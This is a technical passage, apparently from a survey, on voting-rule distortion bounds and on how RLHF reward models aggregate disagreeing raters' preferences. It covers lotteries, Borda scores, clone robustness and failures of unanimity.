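Gölz and colleagues object that the distance model rules out plausible tastes. If one rater has high utility for x and y, another who has high utility for x must also have high utility for y. Suppose one rater reads English and French and is happy with an answer in either language, while another reads only English. The first rater is close to both answers and the second is close to the English one, so the model puts the second close to the French answer too. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the triangle inequality holds however many there are.

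Both sets of utilities we assigned to the programmers and beginners also violate the inequality if each rater's cost is 1 minus her utility. In case one, the programmers have a cost of 0 for bare code and 0.1 for code with a short explanation, and the beginners have a cost of 0 for code with the explanation. The beginners' cost for bare code should then be at most 0.1, but it is 1. In case two the groups' roles are reversed, and again a cost that should be at most 0.1 is 1.

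| | Average cost of A | Average cost of B | Actual ratio | Highest ratio under distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 0.45 | 0.055 | A costs 8.2 times as much as B | 2.64 |
| Case two | 0.045 | 0.55 | B costs 12.2 times as much as A | 3.44 |

Plurality Veto picks A in both cases. In the first case, A's cost is about eight times that of the best response, despite the rule's guarantee of at most three times.

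Adding 0.5 to every cost, on the grounds that no response is perfect and costs of zero are unrealistic, satisfies the inequality but makes the guarantee of 3 trivial. All costs then lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Any three add up to at least 1.5, so the inequality holds, and the ratio in case one falls to 1.71. But no response can cost more than three times as much as any other, so even a rule that always picked the worst response would achieve 3. The guarantee is informative to a developer only if costs vary by more than a factor of three, and such costs can violate the inequality.

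Cai and colleagues accept that the model may seem a curious choice, but they offer a better defense, which doesn't require it to be true. They argue that a rule with low distortion must do well in every space that fits the rankings, so it is unlikely to behave unreasonably. Comparisons between rules are also more credible under this model than under the unit-sum model. Copeland scores better than plurality, which scores badly because it splits votes among near-copies. The best guarantee under the model is also the same for four responses as for a million.

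The guarantee also extends to other measures of cost. Cai and colleagues cite a result by Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy that a rule with distortion D for average cost has distortion at most D + 2 for a broad class of measures, including the highest cost that any single rater bears. The highest cost to any rater under Plurality Veto's choice is therefore at most five times the lowest maximum cost that any response achieves. This partly addresses the complaint that averages ignore how costs are distributed among people.

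This defense is a good reason to reject a rule that does badly when costs are distances, but a weaker reason to expect a factor of 3 in practice, because "every space that fits the rankings" still leaves out the English-only reader. A developer can't check the assumption by collecting more rankings, since every set of rankings fits some space, and would instead need evidence about how strongly raters feel. Distances seem most plausible for qualities that vary by degree, such as length or political slant, where people who like the same answer probably want similar things. They are least plausible when a response must meet a practical requirement, such as a language the reader knows or a format their software accepts, because someone who can use several versions may have little in common with someone who can use only one.

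A developer who doesn't know whether to treat costs as distances or assume that utilities sum to one can use a rule with a guarantee for each case. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* proposes *Pruned Plurality Veto*, which discards responses that few people rank first and runs Plurality Veto on the rest. Discarding them protects welfare when utilities sum to one, for the same reason that plurality does well there. For any positive ε the developer chooses, the rule's distortion is at most 9 + ε if costs are distances and of order m²/ε if utilities sum to one. The first guarantee is about three times worse than the best possible, and the second has the best possible order of growth for a deterministic rule. The weaker first guarantee may be worth accepting with a short list of responses, but with thousands of responses the m² bound gives almost no protection if the distance assumption fails.

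## Lotteries and pairwise win rates under distance costs, 2017–2026

When costs are distances, a lottery can guarantee an average cost below three times the lowest possible, but no rule that returns a single response can. The best known guarantee for a lottery was a factor of 2.753 for about three years, then fell to 2.1248 in August and September 2026, close to a proven limit of about 2.1126. However, the rules with the lowest guarantees use every rater's complete ranking, and developers who train language models usually keep only win rates. With win rates alone, the best lottery guarantees a factor of 3, which no rule that returns a single response can match.

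### A coin flip between two responses

In the earlier example, two raters disagree about responses a and b. One response has a total cost of about 1 and the other about 3, but the rankings don't show which is which. If a lottery draws a with probability p, its expected total cost is about p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p when a is the better response, and about 1 + 2p when b is. Both are about 2 when p = 1/2, and any other p makes one of them larger, so no lottery rule can guarantee an expected cost below a factor of 2 times the lower total cost.

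The same reasoning works when a share w of the raters prefers a to b. Response a can cost up to 2/w − 1 times as much as b, and b up to 2/(1 − w) − 1 times as much as a. The lottery that minimizes the worst-case distortion draws a with probability w²/(w² + (1 − w)²). For the 55 programmers and 45 beginners, it draws A (the bare code) about 60 percent of the time and B (the code with a short explanation) otherwise. The distortion on those rankings is then 1.98, compared with 2.64 for always choosing A. Distortion under the best lottery is highest when raters are evenly split, where it equals 2, so a lottery over two responses can always guarantee a distortion of at most 2.

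Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured in 2017 that, for any number of responses, the rankings are enough to choose a lottery whose expected cost is at most twice the minimum. Two teams independently disproved this by finding a set of rankings that fits several arrangements of raters and responses, where every lottery's expected cost is more than twice the minimum in at least one arrangement. Shah reports that Pulyassary and Swamy found an example with seven responses that gives a lower bound of 2.0631 on this ratio, and that Charikar and Ramakrishnan found a series of examples whose lower bound approaches 2.1126 as the number of responses grows.

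Charikar and Ramakrishnan also made bad arrangements much easier to find. Suppose a rater prefers x to y, but x is farther from the best response than y is. By the triangle inequality, her distance from the best response is at least half the difference between those two distances. In the worst arrangement, each rater is as close to the best response as these lower bounds allow, and the other responses are as far from her as possible. A search therefore needs only each response's distance from the best one, instead of a distance for every rater and response. The proofs of the 2.753 and 2.1248 guarantees both rely on this simplification.

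### Maximal lotteries

Most of the improved rules start from a *maximal lottery*, which Kreweras described in 1965. It is defined by a game in which two players each secretly name a response. A rater drawn at random then chooses between the two, and the player who named her choice wins. A maximal lottery is a way of naming responses at random that wins at least half the time, whatever the opponent names. Since the game is the same for both players, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists.

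Suppose that 40 raters rank three responses A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 rank them C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle:

- A beats B by 65 to 35, a margin of 30;
- B beats C by 75 to 25, a margin of 50;
- C beats A by 60 to 40, a margin of 20.

Let p(A), p(B) and p(C) be the probabilities in the lottery. The lottery's expected margin is 20p(C) − 30p(B) if the opponent names A, 30p(A) − 50p(C) if the opponent names B, and 50p(B) − 20p(A) if the opponent names C. None of these margins may be negative, which is possible only if all three are zero, so p(A) = 0.5, p(B) = 0.2 and p(C) = 0.3. In any three-way cycle, the probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the three margins are equal, each response has probability 1/3.

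A maximal lottery randomizes only when the majorities contain a cycle or a tie. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always returns it, because a majority prefers it to any other response. The lottery thus returns A in the 55/45 example and pseudocode in the sorting-function example, where a Condorcet winner had infinite distortion under unit-sum utilities. With distance costs, distortion is at most 3. A 51 percent majority is enough for the lottery to choose a response with certainty, and that response can have up to 2.92 times its rival's distance cost.

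Maximal lotteries also appear in language-model training. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a model towards such a lottery over policies.

### Half maximal lottery, half veto lottery

The simplest lottery, *random dictatorship*, picks a rater at random and returns her favorite response. It also guarantees a distortion of at most 3. The proof is the three-step argument for Plurality Matching, with a random partner in place of the assigned one.

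As Cai and colleagues recount, earlier researchers had shown that two large classes of rules can't do better than 3. One consists of rules that use only win rates, such as maximal lotteries. The other consists of rules that always return some rater's first choice, such as random dictatorship and Plurality Veto.

Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu got below 3 with a rule that sometimes uses a maximal lottery and sometimes returns a random rater's favorite from a shortlist, drawn up using a weighted form of the Copeland comparison. The rule guarantees 2.753, but it draws the shortlist's parameter at random from a carefully tuned interval, and the purpose of these choices is hard to see.

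In August 2026, Frank, in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye, in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, independently found a simpler rule with a guarantee of 2.5. Both replaced the shortlist with a variant of Plurality Veto.

1. Run the version of Plurality Veto in which all raters reduce scores at once, each from the response she likes least among those left. Scores start at each response's share of first places, so the total falls steadily from 1 to 0.
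2. Average each response's score over the whole process. The *veto lottery* draws each response with probability proportional to this average.
3. Use the veto lottery half the time and a maximal lottery the other half.

In the 55/45 example, A starts with a score of 0.55 and B with 0.45. The programmers reduce B's score and the beginners reduce A's, so B's score reaches zero when 82 percent of the time has passed. The veto lottery draws A with probability 0.63 and B with probability 0.37. The maximal lottery always returns A, so the combined rule returns A with a probability of about 0.82.

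The proof shows that each half does well where the other does badly. Take any group S that contains some but not all of the responses. Two numbers matter:

- q is the smallest share of raters who fail to rank a given member of S above everything outside S. It is small when nearly everyone agrees that some member of S beats all the outsiders.
- ℓ is the chance that the lottery draws an outsider and that a randomly chosen rater prefers every member of S to it.

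Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu had proved that if ℓ ≤ λq for every group S, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ. For a maximal lottery, ℓ is at most the smaller of q and 1/2. For the veto lottery, ℓ is at most q². Either lottery alone requires λ = 1, which gives a distortion bound of 3, but the hard case is q = 1/2 for the maximal lottery and q = 1 for the veto lottery. The average of the two bounds on ℓ never exceeds 3q/4, so the combined rule has λ = 3/4 and a distortion of at most 2.5.

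The q² comes from how scores fall. Let R be the outsiders' total score at a given moment. While an outsider has a score above zero, any rater who prefers all of S to it must be reducing some outsider's score, because her least favorite remaining response can't be in S. The share of such raters is therefore at most the rate at which R is falling. Summing 2R times that rate over the whole process gives the square of R's starting value. R starts as the share of first places held by outsiders, which is at most q.

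Ye also proved that no other weighting of the two halves can improve on 2.5. The proof uses one set of rankings with a response O, a narrow Condorcet winner M, and many other responses, each the favorite of one small group. The rankings fit two different spaces.

- In the first space, just under half the raters are at O and the rest are halfway between O and M. M then costs almost three times as much as O, while the veto lottery costs about twice as much.
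- In the second space, every rater is one unit from O and from whatever she ranks above it, and three units from everything else. Each group's favorite then costs almost three times as much as O, and M about twice as much.

If the rule uses the veto lottery with probability λ, its distortion is close to 3 − λ in the first space and 2 + λ in the second, and the larger of these is always at least 2.5. Choosing λ based on the rankings can't help because both spaces produce the same rankings.

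### Stable lotteries

The next improvement came from changing the game behind maximal lotteries. In the new version, the defender draws k responses independently from her lottery and the challenger names one. The challenger wins if a random rater prefers his response to all k of hers. The defender's best lottery is a *stable k-lottery*, and an aggregation rule chooses the output by drawing from it once. The committees in the Stable Lottery Rule of Ebadian and colleagues come from a closely related game.

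The challenger wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1), by the same minimax argument that showed stable distributions over committees exist.

This limit matters because the most damaging raters prefer the best response to everything the lottery might draw. Such a rater may be exactly at the best response, so she adds nothing to its total distance from the raters but a lot to the lottery's. If a share s of the raters are there and the rest are halfway between the best response and the lottery's responses, the distortion is 1 + 2s/(1 − s). The share s can reach 1/2 under a maximal lottery, which gives a distortion of 3, but only 1/3 under a stable 2-lottery, which gives 2.

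Stable 2-lotteries do worse on other arrangements, but Cai and colleagues proved that the distortion never exceeds 7/3, or about 2.33. Stable 3-lotteries have the same guarantee. For larger k the guarantee gets worse again, reaching about 2.58 at k = 10 and approaching 3 as k grows. With many draws, only responses that raters place near the very top do well in the game, and the lottery starts to resemble random dictatorship. It then gives little probability to a response that most people find quite good but few rank first.

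The rules give quite different lotteries for the 55 programmers and 45 beginners:

| Rule | Chance of A | Distortion on these rankings | Guarantee for all rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 1 | 2.64 | 3 |
| Half maximal, half veto | 0.82 | 2.34 | 2.5 |
| Stable 2-lottery | 0.65 | 2.06 | 2.33 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.55 | 2.10 | 3 |
| Best lottery for each set of rankings | 0.60 | 1.98 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

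Random dictatorship does well here because raters ranked only two responses first, but it does badly when almost every rater has a different favorite. The rule in the last row computes the least risky lottery for each set of rankings. No rule can have a better guarantee, but the guarantee is hard to work out directly. Researchers bound it from above by analyzing simpler lotteries, since the least risky lottery is at least as good as any of them.

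Shah let the number of draws be random. The defender must choose one lottery before she knows how many draws she will get, so it has to do reasonably well with both few and many. Using a separate stable lottery for each possible number of draws does not have the same effect. With a suitable distribution over 1, 2, 9 and 10 draws, the guarantee is 2.1441. Shah also proved that no distribution over the number of draws can bring the guarantee below 2.136, and Cai and colleagues report that a later version of his work has an upper bound of roughly 2.136.

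Suppose a rater prefers the challenger's response to a fraction r of the defender's lottery, measured by probability. With k draws, the challenger wins her vote with probability r^k. Cai and colleagues generalized the game further by allowing any continuous, nondecreasing function of r in place of r^k, and a computer search found one that guarantees 2.1248. No such function can guarantee less than 2.1232, so a rule that reached 2.1126 would need a different approach. Cai and colleagues doubt that a natural rule will ever match 2.1126 exactly, because the rankings behind that bound are so contrived.

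Language models did much of this mathematics. Shah says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced all his proofs with significant guidance from him, and that he verified them. Cai and colleagues say the main ideas in their analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. They had asked GPT-5.6 Sol about stable k-lotteries, and the bound of 7/3 surprised them. They then spent several weeks with the model simplifying its later proofs.

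The proof of the 2.5 bound takes about a page, and two people found it independently. Both later bounds depend on inequalities that only a computer can check in full. Shah checked his with exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors. Cai and colleagues published their checking scripts. They also report a proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, that the best guarantee for their family is between 2.12465 and 2.12466.

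### What win rates leave out

In many preference datasets, each rater compares only two responses to a prompt. The developer can then estimate what share of raters prefers one response to another, but not how any one rater would rank all the responses. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that RLHF data is now widely collected this way, and that the method is cheap because a developer can estimate each share by asking random raters about random pairs.

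A developer who has only pairwise win rates can choose a worse lottery than one who has complete rankings. Suppose there are 100 responses and every pair splits the raters evenly. Any lottery must draw some response x at most 1 percent of the time. Half the raters may rank x first and the other half may rank it last, with the other 99 responses in every order equally often. Suppose also that the first half of the raters are at x, the other 99 responses are together at a second point, and the remaining raters are midway between. Each of the 99 is then three times as far from the raters on average as x is, so the lottery's expected average distance is at least 2.98 times that of x. Random dictatorship, which uses complete rankings, would draw x half the time, for a factor of 2.

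The ratio approaches 3 as the number of responses grows, so no lottery based on win rates can guarantee a ratio below 3. Maximal lotteries use only win rates and achieve exactly 3. Randomizing with only win rates therefore gives a developer the same guarantee as using complete rankings to pick a response without randomizing.

A single choice based on win rates has a worse guarantee, though nobody knows exactly how much worse. Copeland guarantees 5, and Munagala and Wang's rule guarantees 4.24. Charikar and colleagues lowered this to 3.9312 with the *Unblanketed Set* rule, which picks a response that passes a test against every rival. They proved that such a response always exists. A response j passes against a rival i if j has a tolerable result against some stand-in k, which can be i itself or a response that a large enough majority prefers to i. The result is tolerable if j doesn't lose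 to k too heavily, or if j loses somewhat more heavily but also does well against some fourth response that k doesn't beat by much. If most raters prefer k to i, k can't be much worse than i, so a tolerable result against k also limits how much worse j can be than i.

*Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) replaced the fourth response with a chain of any length. In its *Path-Unblanketed Set* rule, the chain runs from j to the stand-in k. The rule allows a link from response y to response z if the share of raters who prefer z to j is at most √2 times the share who prefer y to k. The guarantee is 1 + 2√2, or about 3.8284, and a longer chain doesn't weaken it because each step of the cost comparison needs only one link.

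The rule can select the minority's choice even in simple cases. A response passes directly against a rival if at least 41.4 percent of raters prefer it to that rival, so both A and B qualify in the 55/45 example. A fixed tie-breaking order then decides between them. The guarantee covers every qualifying response, so a developer could choose the one with the most support without weakening the guarantee.

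Lin and Wang proved that no rule of this kind can guarantee a cost below 3.1828 times the lowest. Their example has 17 responses and 17 different populations of raters with identical win rates, so a rule must pick the same response for all the populations. Whichever response it picks, that response's cost is at least 3.1828 times the lowest in one of the populations. The previous lower bound was 3.1128, from an example with five responses.

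Keeping only win rates loses little or nothing when the list is short. With up to four responses, win rates are enough to guarantee a distortion of 3 for a single choice. With five or six, Lin and Wang's rule guarantees 3.3346 if the factor √2 is lowered to about 1.167, according to a computer-assisted proof. The loss may therefore be small for a developer choosing from a list as short as those the InstructGPT contractors ranked.

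A developer who records only which response won each majority vote loses more. Put responses C, B and A on a line at 0, 1 and 2. Nearly half the raters are at 0.5 and rank them C, B, A, and nearly half are at 1 and rank them B, A, C. A few others rank them A, C, B, which gives C a narrow majority over B and A a narrow majority over C, while B beats A almost unanimously. Each response wins one vote and loses one, so a rule that uses only these results has no basis for preferring B and may well pick A. The average distance from raters to A is about 1.25, 5 times the distance of about 0.25 to B. Copeland's rule uses only the majority results and guarantees a factor of 5, which is the best possible without a lottery. Lin and Wang report Frank and Lederer's result that the best lottery guarantees 4.

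Information about groups of three responses helps a great deal. A stable 2-lottery depends only on how often each response is a rater's favorite within each group of three, because the game that defines it compares one response with two others. Cai and colleagues proved that no lottery can improve on its guarantee of 7/3 using only the frequencies of all rankings of three responses.

| Information kept | Best guarantee for a single response | Best guarantee for a lottery |
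|---|---|---|
| Complete rankings | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Shares of raters giving each ranking of three responses | between 3 and 3.8284 | 7/3 (about 2.33) |
| Win rates | between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |
| The winner of each majority vote | 5 | 4 |

(The upper limit for single responses in the second row follows from the third, because rankings of three responses determine the win rates.)

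For a lottery, rankings of groups of three give most of the benefit of complete rankings. They reduce the guarantee from 3 to 2.33, and complete rankings lower it by only another 0.2 or so. A developer who collects rankings and then splits them into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, discards the information about groups of three that it has already paid for. Collecting that information from scratch costs more than collecting pairs, since ten responses form 45 pairs but 120 groups of three, and each group needs enough raters for a reliable estimate. Charikar and colleagues suggest that raters may not need to rank a whole group, because the rules they studied use only each rater's favorite and least favorite response in it.

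### Lotteries in a language model

Lotteries are easier to defend for language models than for elections, where one unlucky draw binds everybody for years, because a language model already samples a new output each time someone asks. The guarantees limit the expected cost, and over thousands of users the average cost will be close to it.

Individual users may still get poor answers. Even with a guarantee of 2.1248, a lottery can draw a response ten times as costly as the best one for up to one user in eight, if everyone else gets the best. Jia and Peng (2026) give limits for single draws in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*. Any response that a maximal lottery can draw costs at most about 8.1 times as much as the best, but the veto lottery has no such limit because it may draw the favorite of a very small group. They therefore remove responses that run out of score early. If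 a response has to last for half of the process, it costs at most five times as much as the best, and the guarantee for the whole lottery rises only from 2.5 to about 2.71.

Another objection to lotteries is that two people who ask the same question can receive different answers. With code, this may mean only that one user gets an explanation and another doesn't. The difference matters more when the answers disagree in substance, for example on whether someone qualifies for a benefit, because both users have the same claim to the better answer. The fact that a model's wording already varies is a weak defense of lotteries, because a lottery between A and B by design gives some users the answer that suits them less.

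A developer could run the lottery once for each question and give everyone who asks it the same response. The expected cost stays the same and the answers are consistent, but a bad draw affects everyone who asks that question. Good and bad draws average out only over many different questions, so this seems reasonable for a general assistant but poor for a system that answers a few important questions.

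A short list of possible answers would at least make the variation easy to inspect. Under *bounded randomness*, the rule makes a fixed-length list of responses, possibly with repeats, and picks one entry uniformly at random. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) introduced the idea and showed that some fixed length guarantees distortion below 3, whatever the number of raters or responses. Jia and Peng proved that 164 entries suffice and that the guarantee slowly approaches 2.5 as the list grows. Their formula gives about 2.78 for 802 entries. Nobody has ruled out a guarantee below 3 with only two entries, though it can't be below 7/3. A developer could review two answers by hand for an important question, but reviewing 164 is hardly practical.

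Lotteries also limit the loss when costs are not distances. In the two cases with fixed utilities for the programmers and beginners, A alone cost 8.2 times as much as the best response in case one, and B alone cost 12.2 times as much in case two. The stable 2-lottery, which draws A 65 percent of the time, costs on average 5.7 times as much as the best response in case one and 4.9 times as much in case two. Its guarantee of 2.33 does not apply because these costs violate the triangle inequality. The lottery costs less than the worse response in each case but more than the best, so a developer with good evidence about which case holds would do better to pick a single response.

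## What a single reward model chooses when raters disagree, 2017–2026

Researchers designed most of the rules in the last two sections to keep distortion low. RLHF settles disagreements among raters by fitting one reward function to all their comparisons, though it was not designed as a voting rule. Under fairly simple conditions, that function ranks responses by Borda score. Borda has infinite distortion when each rater's utilities sum to one, and its worst-case distortion is as high as plurality's when costs are distances.

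### The assumption that disagreement is noise

From 2017 onwards, the papers that established RLHF fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to all raters' answers. If 45 of 100 raters prefer B to A, then under this model A is slightly better and those 45 answers are errors.

Sometimes this does no harm. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or how she read the instructions. They prove that the reward model still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context shifts the utility of each response by an independent random amount, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for all responses. Careless slips might roughly fit this condition, but the split between programmers and beginners in case one doesn't,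 because the two groups' utilities differ widely for bare code and only slightly for code with a short explanation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favor answers that omit the grant, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives low-income students of information they need to pay for college.

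### Why the reward follows the Borda score

Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, the reward model can give each response any score, and both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the comparison distribution μ. Fitting the model then means choosing r to minimize the average of −P(x over y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) over the pairs, where P(x over y) is the share of raters who prefer x to y.

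1. If the developer raises r(x) slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the average of σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x over y), taken over opponents y drawn from μ.
2. At the minimum this average is zero for every x. The average of σ(r(x) − r(y)), which is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for x, therefore equals the average of P(x over y), which is the Borda score of x.
3. The predicted win rate rises with r(x), and every response faces the same distribution of opponents. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

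The fitted model matches each response's average win rate but can be badly wrong about individual pairs. If raters see each pair in the 55/45 example equally often, the best fit assigns rewards of 0.53 to B, 0 to A and −0.99 to C.

| Pair | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

For each response, the model's predictions have the correct average (for B, 63 and 82 percent average 72.5), but the model predicts that a majority prefers B to A when a majority actually prefers A. If the developer deletes C, the model fits the one remaining pair exactly, and A's reward is 0.20 higher than B's.

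B gets a higher reward than A whenever C makes up more than a tenth of the responses drawn for comparison. This is because B's win rate against C is 45 percentage points higher than A's, while its win rate against A or B is only 5 points lower, counting a response against itself as a tie.

The third step of the proof fails if responses face different kinds of opponents, for example because the developer pairs long answers with long ones. The rewards may then not follow average win rates. Developers usually add a small penalty on large rewards, because the reward of a response that never loses would otherwise grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, even with this penalty, the rewards rank responses by Borda score when all pairs are equally likely to be compared.

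The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so in 1957. They all assumed that the model was correct, in which case the best player also has the best average record and no conflict arises. In 2009 Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and worked out what it implies when raters want different things.

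This affects evaluation as well as training. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models based on users' comparisons, also fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, so it effectively ranks models by Borda score.

### Majority labels

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the individual answers on a pair with the majority's answer before fitting the reward model, and discard the size of the majority as noise. Each P(x over y) then becomes 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of opponents it beats by majority. The Copeland rule ranks responses by this same share.

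In the 55/45 example, A now wins all its comparisons, B wins half and C wins none. The reward model prefers A whether or not C is included. Seemingly routine data cleaning has changed the winner and given the developer a better guarantee under distance costs, though rules that use the vote shares do better still.

The change is complete only if the label records the majority of the whole population, and developers rarely ask that many people about one pair. With three raters per pair, the majority label favors A over B about 57 percent of the time instead of 55, and B keeps the higher reward. If the number of raters is odd and every pair is equally common, A overtakes B only at 19 raters per pair. Taking the majority of three or five answers is therefore still much closer to Borda.

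### Near-duplicate responses

C has influence in the example because Borda scores depend on what else is on the list. For language models, the list comes from a sampler that may return the same answer in many wordings. If it returns ten wordings of A and one each of B and C, then C makes up only a twelfth of the responses, and A's reward rises above B's even though no rater has changed her mind.

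*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the standard method of fitting a reward model fails a formal test, *robustness to approximate clones*. A method passes if adding a response very close to an existing one changes every reward very little and gives the copy nearly the same reward as the original.

Their repair gives each response a weight w(x) according to how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Closeness comes from an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the text so that similar texts lie near each other. The weight w(x) is the fraction of the whole space that lies nearer to x than to any other response in the data. The developer then minimizes

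−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x over y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where the first sum runs over pairs of responses and the second is the penalty on large rewards, whose strength is λ. In one example, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth response, close to the third, takes over most of its weight, and together the two have 0.42. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

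The weighted reward ranks responses by their average win rate against opponents drawn in proportion to w, so ten wordings of A count for about as much as one did. Whether A or B comes first still depends on whether C's weight exceeds a tenth. The weighting therefore makes the result stable but doesn't show that it is right. The ranking now depends on the embedding and on what counts as the whole space, instead of on the sampler.

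The guarantee also assumes that no rater's utility changes sharply between neighboring responses. This is plausible for paraphrases but less so for code, where one wrong character can make a program useless while barely changing its embedding.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, adding near-copies to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. The experiment shows that the failure can occur outside a proof, but its raters were simulated. Procaccia and colleagues also say that it does not indicate how common near-copies are in practice.

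Replacing the reward model with a maximal lottery would solve only part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### A response that everybody prefers can get the lower reward

If each response's score can be set independently, the reward model at least scores x above y whenever every rater prefers x to y. Each rater then also prefers x to everything she ranks below y, so x has the higher Borda score. But scores in real reward models can't be set independently, because the model computes them from features of the text so that it can score responses nobody has rated.

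Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in 2024 that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of fixed features can break unanimity. For a broad class of loss functions, including the usual one, the fitted reward can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

Suppose four responses differ only in length and accuracy, and the reward model must fit one weight to length and one to accuracy. Sixty percent of raters like long answers and 40 percent like short ones. All of them want accuracy, but a page of length matters twice as much to them as a point of accuracy. Raters compare every pair of responses equally often and make no mistakes.

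| Response | Pages | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 5.1 | −0.01 |
| Y | 2 | 5.0 | 0.21 |
| Z | 6 | 9.0 | 0.49 |

Every rater prefers X to W because X is just as long and slightly more accurate. But the best-fitting reward model adds about 0.21 to the reward for each page and subtracts about 0.14 for each point of accuracy, so X gets the lowest reward of all the responses.

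The negative weight comes from the other comparisons. Raters split 60 to 40 on length whether two answers differ by one page or by five, but a model that used length alone would have to predict a much larger majority for Z over W than for Y over W. It can reduce the predicted majority for Z by putting a negative weight on accuracy, which Z has and the others lack. The unanimous vote for X over W favours a positive weight, but it has little effect on the fit because the two differ by only a tenth of a point. Training a language model on this reward would push it towards long, inaccurate answers that no rater wants.

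Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure beyond the linear case in 2026, to richer classes of reward function. This matters because developers usually train the features together with the weights, which the linear case may be too simple to capture. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is rare in practice, but they care about it because every standard voting rule follows a unanimous preference, so a method that doesn't discards the clearest signal raters can give.

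Estimating each rater's weights separately and then averaging them would avoid the problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses such an average to define the best model for a population with linear utilities. In the example, every rater gives accuracy a weight of 1, so its average weight is also 1, and X beats W. Whenever all raters prefer one response to another, the averaged weights also rank it higher, because an average of positive differences is positive. But a developer can estimate individual weights only by asking each rater for several comparisons.

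Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that some aggregation methods that give raters no reason to misreport are unanimous, but in a much weaker sense that applies only when all raters have identical preferences. This condition does not protect X, because the raters in the example agree about accuracy but not about length.

### Compromise or blandness

Despite the failures described so far, Borda may still be a good way to settle disagreements. Its defenders value it because it favors responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. This seems like a reasonable aim for a general assistant that serves millions of people. Critics reply that this also rewards bland answers, because distinctive answers attract strong opposition as well as strong support.

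Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case that puts the criticism in numbers.

| Response | Utility | Welfare | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| Second | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Third | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The Borda scores count each response as tying with itself. A majority prefers the response with higher welfare in each of the three pairs, so the result isn't caused by majorities preferring worse responses. The reward model still ranks the second response first, although it has less than half the welfare of the best one. The first response loses because the 40 percent of raters who get nothing from it rank it last, and the second gains because raters prefer it to the third 90 percent of the time.

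Someone who cares about the worst-off raters might be happy with this outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across the raters' individual orderings, again assuming that all responses are equally likely opponents. This helps explain the disagreement, because every rater has the same influence, however strongly she feels. Equal influence is attractive if we distrust claims about intensity, but it is a defect if some raters have much more at stake, as the low-income students do.

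The defense is weaker than it first appears because a low percentile isn't the same as a strong objection. A rater who finds ten responses almost equally good must still rank one of them last, and Borda gives it the same score as a last-place response that she can't use. Borda therefore avoids responses that many people rank low on the list they saw, whether or not those responses would harm them. Gölz and colleagues show that how much welfare this can lose depends on how noisy the raters' answers are.

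### How much raters disagree

This matters in practice only if raters' preferences really differ. Halpern and colleagues cite half a dozen studies from 2022 to 2025, including the 2024 PRISM data set, as evidence that people's ideas of correct behavior vary with background and culture. The simplest measure is how often two people give the same answer, which InstructGPT's contractors did 72.6 percent of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, given the same instructions, agreed with 63 percent of the human labels in a 2022 Anthropic data set, and that Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their own raters at a similar rate.

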